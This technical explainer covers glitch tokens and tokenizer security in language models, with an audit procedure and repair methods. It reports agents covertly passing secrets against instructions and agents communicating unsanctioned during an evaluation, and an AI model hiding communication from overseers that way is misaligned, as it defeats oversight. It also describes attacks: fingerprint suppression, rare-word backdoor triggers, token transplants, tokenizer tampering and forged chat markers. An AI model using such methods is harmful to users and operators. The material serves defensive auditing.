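Someone who wants to hide a stolen model would suppress the fingerprint's secret answer rather than rely on ordinary fine-tuning. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) found that two methods of suppressing the answer worked 90% to 100% of the time without changing the weights, while further fine-tuning removed none of the tested fingerprints. The paper tested other secret question-and-answer methods, not UTF, but UTF has the same weakness in principle. As *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially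 Robust?* (2025) explains, the check requires an exact answer, so whoever runs the model can defeat it by altering the output.

A question made of a dozen odd fragments is also easy to recognise and block. *MEraser* (2025) describes this as a conflict between stealth and reliable verification that affects every fingerprint of this type, including UTF. A chat interface also accepts only text, and neighbouring fragments may merge into different tokens, so before training on the question, the owner should check that its text converts back to the same tokens.

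### Rare words as triggers

An attacker can use the same training to plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers have used rare tokens as triggers in language models, and later triggers were stealthier, such as a particular writing style or sentence structure.

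An attacker does not need a glitch token to trigger a backdoor. Uncommon English words also work, even though a tokenizer can split them into several ordinary tokens. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of defences, used such words to trigger eight backdoors in each of four models that write by filling in gaps. Every backdoor succeeded on at least 87 of 100 new prompts. Rare triggers help the attacker because users seldom set them off by accident, and because later training data seldom contain them and so are less likely to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

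*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, calls a backdoor stealthy if the defender has trouble noticing any change in the model, cannot easily provoke the behaviour in an audit, and finds that only the intended trigger works. A single rare token can meet all three conditions if the auditor does not think to try it. However, an auditor with the tokenizer can try every token in the vocabulary one at a time. Triggers based on a style or a subject are harder to rule out because an auditor cannot list every possible style or subject.

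Attackers can also tamper with the vectors or the tokenizer directly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that replaces a trigger word's vector to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) changed only the tokenizer, so that the model misread a chosen word. A developer who checks the weights of a downloaded model but not its tokenizer files would miss this change.

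### Tokens that become harmful in another model

A token can also be harmless in one model and disruptive in another. Developers sometimes combine models with different vocabularies, which requires new vectors for the tokens that the receiving model lacks. Common tools build these without training. They express the token's vector $x$ in the donor model as a weighted sum of the vectors $\phi_j$ of tokens that both models share, then reuse the weights $\beta_j$ in the recipient:

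$$x^{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\,\phi_j^{\text{donor}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^{\text{recipient}} = \sum_j \beta_j\,\phi_j^{\text{recipient}}$$

The method assumes that the same mixture means roughly the same thing in both models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that this assumption can fail. They added a token to a donor model, which almost never wrote it. After the transplant, the recipient model wrote the token often, without any training on poisoned data.

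The first test covered all 20 pairings of five small models. In ten pairings, the recipient wrote the token in at least half of its answers on one or more of three prompt sets, while the donor wrote it in no more than 5% on any set. A second test paired one donor with 13 recipients, using a separate token designed for each. The token appeared in more than 99% of answers from eight recipients, and never in more than 3% of the donor's. Depending on the pair, the output became repetitive or stayed readable with the token scattered through it. The attacker chooses what the token looks like on screen, so it could be an insult or a hidden label.

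The team also tried several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | Worked mainly on prompts similar to the training text; on encyclopedia text the token still appeared in over 87% of answers |
| Merging the model with a clean copy | The token's vector survived |
| Searching the donor for statistically unusual vectors | Could not separate the token from normal ones |
| Land and Bartolo's scanner | Missed the token in all 20 pairings |

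The scanner's failure to detect this attack is weak evidence of how well it finds glitch tokens, because it is built to find under-trained vectors and the attack uses a vector designed to look ordinary in the donor model.

Testing the recipient's behaviour seems more promising, because the attack works only if the recipient writes the token. If a new token appears in 20% of answers, the chance of missing it in 20 independent prompts is about 1%:

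$$(1-0.2)^{20} \approx 0.01$$

This test would miss a token that appears only on unusual subjects, so its prompts need to be varied. Developers can also reject new tokens from a donor unless they need them.

### Whether models develop such channels themselves

Fingerprints, backdoors and transplanted tokens are all designed by people. They are good evidence that a person can build a channel or trigger from unusual tokens, but not that a model would start using one without human help.

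Training could plausibly produce some kind of hidden communication. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models can learn to disguise their reasoning when training supervises it. The title of a 2026 paper, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, suggests that learning to hide a message is much easier than learning to reason in a hidden code. Neither result depends on reserved tokens.

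Reserved tokens would be more likely to carry hidden messages if developers trained models to use them, as training with abstract reasoning tokens does. If later training penalised certain content in the readable text, the model might move that content into the abstract tokens. An experiment could add such a penalty and check whether the penalised content becomes easier to decode from the model's activations at those tokens' positions.

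No known report describes a deployed model spontaneously developing a private code in reserved or under-trained tokens. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because interfaces that return only text would have hidden such a code from most outside observers.

The closest cases involve ordinary text. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of AI agents in a laboratory game learned to pass on a secret through the wording of normal messages, even though their instructions forbade it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found an unsanctioned way to communicate during an internal evaluation, but the messages it quotes are readable text.

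Models can send hidden messages more easily in ordinary wording than in under-trained or reserved tokens, because they already write ordinary words with high probability and those words survive conversion to text well enough for another model to read. A search for unusual token IDs can rule out one kind of channel with little effort, but it would have found nothing suspicious in the wording that Dineen and colleagues' agents used.

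## How to audit and repair a vocabulary

A vocabulary audit records what each token ID stands for, which text produces it and how the model reacts to it. Searching a model's logs for unusual token IDs only works with this information. A full audit requires the model's weights, its tokenizer and a test copy of the software that serves it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
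| 1. Verify the tokenizer file | The deployed file and a trusted copy | Any changed entries, merges or settings | Faults that are also in the trusted copy |
| 2. List every ID | The tokenizer and both tables of vectors | One record per ID, including rows that match no token | Whether the model ever uses the row |
| 3. Test reachability | The text of each ID | IDs that no text produces | Partial byte sequences, which have no text of their own |
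| 4. Rank by weights | Input and output vectors | A shortlist of probably under-trained tokens | Rare tokens with unusually long vectors |
| 5. Test behaviour | The shortlist and a set of prompts | Tokens that the model handles wrongly | Faults that need two tokens or a particular context |
| 6. Test input routes | The written form of each reserved token | The IDs that reach the model by each route | Routes that developers add later |
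| 7. Test output | Reserved token IDs and a sample of answers | Tokens the model can write, and tokens the logs leave out | Tokens the model writes only in rare situations |
| 8. Compare versions | Vectors from before and after fine-tuning | Spare tokens that training has changed | Meanings stored in other layers |

Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example because researchers have published results for several of these steps on it or on Llama 3 8B, which has the same learned tokens.

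### Verifying the tokenizer file

This step comes first because every later step uses the token text stored in the tokenizer. For most open models, the tokenizer is a plain text file that anyone with write access can edit.

Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, demonstrated the risk for the security company HiddenLayer by changing the text of a single vocabulary entry and leaving the weights alone. The model still predicted the same ID, but the tokenizer turned it into different text. One change sent web addresses through another server, another replaced a command the user had asked for, and a third added an extra tool call to every real one. The method also works on GGUF, a format that stores the vocabulary inside the model file. The demonstrations show that the method works, but they did not measure how often anyone uses it. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the tokenizer, so a changed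 entry passes to every model developers derive from the altered one.

An attacker who edits the tokenizer file can also change what the model reads. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives the example of assigning the ID for "allow" to the word "deny", which reverses the instruction before it reaches the model. The usual loading software accepts the edited file because it does not require each string to have its own ID.

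The simplest check is to compute a cryptographic hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does) and compare it with the developer's hash. If the hashes differ, the auditor compares the files entry by entry. The developer's hash is useful only if it comes from a source the attacker could not alter, so Divyanshu recommends that developers sign the whole model package. NVIDIA also advises checking the file when the software loads it, since someone could change a cached copy after the download.

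Without a trusted copy, the auditor can still check that no two strings share an ID. The reachability test in step 3 should also reveal many altered entries. If someone has changed an entry's text, the merges normally still build the old text, so the new text will not convert back to the same ID. An attacker who also changed the merges might evade this test.

### Listing the IDs and testing which ones text can reach

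Llama 3.1 has 128,000 learned tokens and 256 special ones, 248 of which are spare. Its tables of vectors have 128,256 rows, one for each token, so there are no extra rows. In GPT-J, by contrast, this step reveals 143 dummy rows after the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary. These rows need a record too, because software that chooses the next token from the whole output table could select an ID that has no text.

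The reachability test converts each ID to text and back. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Fan and colleagues set aside 229 of the 32,000 tokens this way: 224 unreachable tokens, three special tokens and two that did not convert to valid text. For Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo tested the top 2% of tokens, or 2,540, which implies a list of about 127,000, so they must have excluded roughly 1,250 entries beforehand.

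The result can depend on the version of the tokenizer software. In the Gemma and Yi models, tokens for HTML tags at first appeared unreachable because the software split the tags before looking them up. Google released a fix, and Yi's developer advised against using one version of its tokenizer. An auditor should therefore run the test with the exact version the service uses.

### Choosing a behavioural test

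The ranking in step 4 needs only the weights and, for a model with tied embeddings, a few reference tokens that never occurred in training.

The choice of test in step 5 matters more because it determines what the audit counts as a fault. For the two Llama versions, the count ranges from 556 tokens under Land and Bartolo's strict repetition test to 22,026 under Tang and colleagues' three tasks of copying, spelling and counting characters. The strict test is better for finding tokens the model has hardly seen. Someone who runs a product database would learn more by having the model copy the product names and codes it must reproduce.

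Some faults affect ordinary characters. Land and Bartolo found that in GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break appeared to be untrained, even the tab. They suspect that the developers cleaned the training text in a way that isn't applied to users' text. If so, cleaning users' text the same way would solve the problem without changing the model.

### Sending reserved tokens through every input route

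In step 6, the auditor writes out each reserved token as ordinary text and submits it by every route that untrusted text can take: a user's message, an uploaded document and a tool result. Llama 3.1 has 256 special tokens, so this requires 768 tests, which a script can finish in minutes without running the model. The auditor records the token IDs just before they would enter the model, because different IDs can look the same in a text log.

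The reserved ID should never arrive by any of these routes. If it does, outsiders can forge that token, and forged tokens made injections far more successful against Llama 3.1 8B. The list must include the markers around tool calls and reasoning even when the operator has turned on the standard splitting option, because that option can miss them.

These tests belong on a private copy of the service, because Ding and colleagues showed that one message made of special tokens can crash the software that many users share.

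### Testing what the model can write and what the logs keep

The auditor begins step 7 without running the model, by passing each reserved ID through the software that converts the model's output to text. The auditor then checks what appears on the user's screen, in the text log and in the programs that receive tool calls. If a token disappears from all three, only a log of token IDs can show that the model wrote it. NVIDIA notes that text-only logs may also hide the effects of an altered tokenizer.

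The auditor then measures whether the model ever writes these tokens. If a token is absent from $n$ sampled positions, its true rate $p$ is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the token doesn't appear in a sample of a million positions, its rate is probably below three in a million. A service that generates a billion tokens a day could still produce it up to 3,000 times. This estimate treats positions as independent and assumes that the sample resembles real use. If a token has no legitimate use, it is safer for the software to set its probability to zero before every choice, so that the model can't write it.

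### Finding spare tokens that have gained a meaning

When a developer fine-tunes a model, a spare token may acquire a function that the documentation does not mention. Comparing the vectors from before and after can reveal this. In a model with untied embeddings, weight decay shortens an absent token's input vector without turning it. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors,

$$c_i = \frac{e_i^{\text{before}}\cdot e_i^{\text{after}}}{\lVert e_i^{\text{before}}\rVert\,\lVert e_i^{\text{after}}\rVert}$$

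therefore stays at 1 apart from rounding. A lower value means that the token occurred in the fine-tuning text or that someone edited its vector directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the auditor would compare the base and Instruct versions and expect the chat markers to have turned and the 248 spare tokens to have kept their direction.

Output vectors, and all vectors in a tied model, are harder to interpret because each training step moves all of them. In these cases, the auditor can look for a spare token whose vector has moved differently from the others.

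The comparison also misses meanings learned elsewhere in the network. With LoRA fine-tuning, for example, other layers can learn to respond to a token whose vector never changes. To catch such cases, an auditor can put each spare token in the same prompts and look for one that changes the model's answers more than the others do. An unusual result is only a reason to investigate, since a developer may have used the token for an ordinary purpose.

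### What an outside auditor can do through an interface

An auditor who can only send messages to a model and read its answers can complete parts of this procedure. If the company publishes its tokenizer, the auditor can carry out steps 2 and 3 on the published version, though the service may run a different one. The auditor can also apply step 5 to any string they think to try, and can use related open models to find candidates.

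An auditor can do part of step 6 if the service reports how many tokens each message used. Adding the text of Qwen3's turn-opening marker to a message should raise the count by one if the tokenizer recognises the marker and by six if it does not. The evidence is indirect because the company may remove or rewrite the text before counting. The auditor needs the company's permission because of the risk of a crash.

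An outside auditor could detect some changes to the tokenizer file by asking the model to copy a long list of common strings. But the auditor cannot verify the file itself, rank or compare token vectors, or see tokens that the interface removes from answers, unless the company returns token IDs and shares the weights.

### Three repairs inside the model

After an audit finds glitch tokens, a developer who has the model's weights can change how the model processes them. Three published methods do this at different points in the computation.

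GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, acts while the model is running. It first finds values in the later feed-forward blocks that are almost always active, or almost always inactive, for normal tokens. When a glitch token pushes one of these values out of its usual range, GlitchProber moves it back. This requires monitoring every run, which slows responses.

GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues' work on glitch tokens and refusals, changes the token's input vector once and needs no training. It blends the vector with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens and keeps the result if the model's behaviour improves. However, an absent token's vector may be mostly random, in which case its neighbours are unrelated to its text. The edit could then make the network process the token like a normal one without giving it any information about the token's text.

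GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, trains a small LoRA add-on with the correct answers to prompts about glitch tokens. The add-on changes a weight matrix $W$ in the later feed-forward blocks to

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin trained matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ a scaling factor (both are 4 in the paper). The software sets $\lambda$ to 1 when the prompt contains a known glitch token and to 0 otherwise. The add-on contains less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model.

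### Why deleting the merge rule does more harm than good

A repair can also change the tokens the model receives without changing the model. The obvious approach is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the text as smaller tokens.

Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. It repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens, about 8,100, but about 10,300 tokens that had previously worked began to fail, so the total share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8 27B, the share rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

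The damage occurs because BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8 27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Without the merge that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" reaches the model as three pieces, and the model fails the test. Deleting earlier merges as well damaged more normal tokens without consistently repairing more glitch tokens.

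### How GlitchPatch replaces a token

GlitchPatch avoids this damage by replacing the glitch token's ID only after the tokenizer has finished. It substitutes the IDs of other tokens that spell out the same bytes. The word "Infrastructure" is safe because the tokenizer encodes it as a single ID, so the ID for "rastructure" does not appear in the output.

Tang and colleagues prepare the replacements in advance:

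1. For each glitch token, the tool finds the ways to write its bytes with tokens that passed all three tests. It may use any such token in the vocabulary, including ones that BPE would not have chosen for this text.
2. It ranks these candidates by how often their parts fail a few short tests. For a candidate made of tokens $v_1,\dots,v_k$, the score is

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(v_j) + 0.5\sum_{j=2}^{k} f(v_{j-1},v_j) + 0.02\,(k-1)$$

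where $f$ is the failure rate of a token or of a neighbouring pair, and a low score is better.

3. It puts the eight best candidates into full prompts. A candidate must pass one check each for copying, spelling and counting, and then faces 12 further prompts. If the model passed $m$ of the 12 with the original token, and the candidate repairs $a$ failures but breaks $b$ passes, its value is

$$U = \frac{a}{12} - \frac{2b}{m} - 0.02\,\frac{k-1}{8}$$

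4. The candidate with the highest value has to pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, or if no candidate has a value above 0.05, the original token stays.

For step 3, suppose the model passed six prompts with the original token. A three-token candidate that fixes five failures and causes none has a value of 0.41. If it also makes one of those six prompts fail, its value falls to 0.08, which is just enough to continue.

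At runtime, the software only has to look up each ID in a table and substitute the replacement. Each replacement adds at most eight tokens.

Much of the result comes from the search. In Qwen3.8 27B, testing only the top-ranked candidate repaired 71.8% of glitch tokens, testing eight repaired 87.5%, and testing sixteen repaired 87.9%. Simply undoing the last merge, and only where the glitch token appeared, repaired 41.9%.

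In Llama 3.1 8B, GlitchPatch repaired 18,722 of the 22,026 glitch tokens and left 3,304 unrepaired. Preparing the table took 0.61 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

This method cannot repair every glitch token. In Qwen3.8 27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no alternative because they were single bytes or other short units. The method also changes only the input, so it does nothing when the model generates a glitch token. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they fine-tune the model or change its vocabulary.

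### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same ten models. A token counts as repaired if it passes all three tasks afterwards. The table gives averages, except for the number of normal tokens broken, which is a total out of about 1.58 million.

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
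| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The comparison comes from the developers of GlitchPatch, several of whom also developed GlitchEdit, and no independent team has repeated it. The original papers reported higher repair rates: 50.1% for GlitchProber (Zhang and colleagues) and 86.9% for GlitchCleaner (Fan and colleagues). The comparison's stricter definition of a glitch does not explain its lower figures, because GlitchProber repaired 22.9% and GlitchCleaner 68.3% even when Tang and colleagues counted only the copying task. But Tang and colleagues tested different models, and the way they adapted the older methods to those models may have put the methods at a disadvantage. The 86.9% reported for GlitchCleaner may also be too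 high, because its training uses the same prompt wording that identified the glitch tokens.

The counts of broken normal tokens are tiny, but they suggest that the versions of the older methods in the comparison may not have worked exactly as designed. GlitchCleaner's add-on should have no effect when the prompt contains no known glitch token, so it should break a normal token only if the test prompt also contains a glitch token. Editing a token's input vector in an untied model such as Llama 3.1 8B should affect only prompts that contain that token, yet the comparison lists 11 broken tokens for GlitchEdit in that model.

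GlitchPatch's zero follows from its design, because a prompt without a glitch token reaches the model unchanged. The earlier test on neighbouring words is more informative. Across 1,500 sentences, GlitchPatch corrected six answers and made seven correct ones wrong.

The repairs also raised average accuracy in tests closer to real use, which covered names, sentences and code, from 45.2% to 46.8% with GlitchProber, 51.9% with GlitchEdit, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch. Even 67.8% is far from reliable, so a service that must reproduce an identifier exactly should copy it with ordinary software instead of asking the model to write it.

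### Safety after repair

Tang and colleagues measured how often three of the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests containing a glitch token, and the ranking changes under this measure.

| Repair | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8 27B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 22.1% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 15.8% | 19.6% | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | 11.2% | 14.1% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
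| GlitchEdit | 6.2% | 7.6% | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | 4.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 6.1% |

GlitchEdit repaired fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but removed 62% of the unsafe answers, compared with GlitchCleaner's 33%. A model can evidently learn to copy a token correctly without fully regaining its refusals. GlitchEdit may do better on safety because it moves the token's vector closer to normal ones before the first layer, so the whole network receives more familiar input. GlitchCleaner intervenes only in later layers and trains on copying, spelling and similar tasks, which have little to do with refusing.

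In their earlier study, Tang and colleagues reported that GlitchEdit reduced unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%, a much larger drop than in this comparison. There is still no baseline without glitch tokens, so the 6.1% that remains with GlitchPatch could be the models' ordinary failure rate or an effect of the tokens it did not repair.

None of the four methods addresses forged chat markers, and GlitchPatch leaves special tokens unchanged by design. The repair for a marker that fails step 6 is to encode untrusted text separately.

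### Removing leftover fragments

Developers can also remove tokens left over from merging without testing how each one behaves. Sun and colleagues' LiteToken first tokenizes text as usual, then splits any leftover token into its parts and merges the parts again without using the removed tokens. Where the original tokenizer produced " cor" and "ruptions", LiteToken produces " corruption" and "s". GlitchPatch would have kept " cor" and replaced only "ruptions".

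Unlike GlitchPatch, LiteToken also deletes the fragments' output vectors, so the model can no longer write them. Sun and colleagues report that existing models keep their overall performance without further training. Removing a tenth of the vocabulary would cut the parameters by only 2.6% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.5% in one with 32 billion. Sun and colleagues chose the fragments from English web text, so developers of a coding model should check how often those fragments occur in code before removing them.

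For a new model, the developer can leave the fragments out from the start. *Pruned BPE* (2026) keeps the ordinary merging procedure but gives an ID only to tokens that are still useful once merging has finished. In the earlier example, " TheNitrome" would still be a step towards " TheNitromeFan" but would get no ID, leaving its place in the vocabulary free for a more useful token.

### Preventing under-trained tokens

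Complete strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" entered the vocabulary because one source repeated them, so dropping fragments does not remove them. The basic precaution is to train the tokenizer on a sample of the model's training text. Before training the model, the developer can also run the finished tokenizer over the training text and count how often each token appears. A token that never appears is easy to replace at that stage.

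*From Where Words Come* changes the merging rule itself, for models that write code. Ordinary BPE merges the pair with the highest frequency $F$. The new method also counts the number of code repositories $R$ and programming languages $L$ in which the pair occurs, and merges the pair with the highest

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

A variable name that occurs 100,000 times in a single repository scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A pair that occurs 1,000 times across 500 repositories and ten languages scores about 62,000.

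The researchers tested the rule on models with 100 million parameters and vocabularies of 32,768 tokens. With ordinary BPE, 640 of the 646 tokens on the shortlist were under-trained, compared with 44 under the new rule. Most of the remaining failures were unavoidable fragments such as "OOLEAN", from "BOOLEAN". The improvement may be larger than this difference, because almost the whole BPE shortlist was under-trained and there are probably more under-trained tokens below it. On code from newer repositories, the new tokenizer used 31,567 of its tokens, compared with 29,240 for ordinary BPE, and encoded the text in slightly fewer tokens. The finished tokenizer works like any other and is just as fast.

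Nobody has yet tested the rule on larger models or ordinary prose. For prose, the developer would have to count documents or websites instead of repositories. Counting documents might not have excluded the usernames from r/counting, which occur in many separate threads, but counting websites probably would have.

How a vocabulary grows also affects the number of glitch tokens. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens for English and Indian languages. For the last tenth of the vocabulary, the researchers allowed merges across spaces, so the tokenizer learned common phrases such as "in the morning" instead of ever rarer parts of words. A model with this tokenizer had far fewer suspected glitch tokens than one whose tokenizer had continued with ordinary merges on the same text. The researchers identified these tokens by their vectors and did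 not confirm them with prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Both teams added a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training text. These tokens give later auditors a reliable reference for step 4, which is especially useful in tied models because the ranking there depends on one.

Replacing a poor tokenizer after training is possible but takes much more computation. Rana and colleagues swapped their tokenizer into an existing Llama model with one billion parameters, started each new token's vector at the average of the vectors for its pieces under the old tokenizer, and trained the vector tables on 40 billion tokens of text. The model's average score on English tests stayed at 0.34, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.32 to 0.29.
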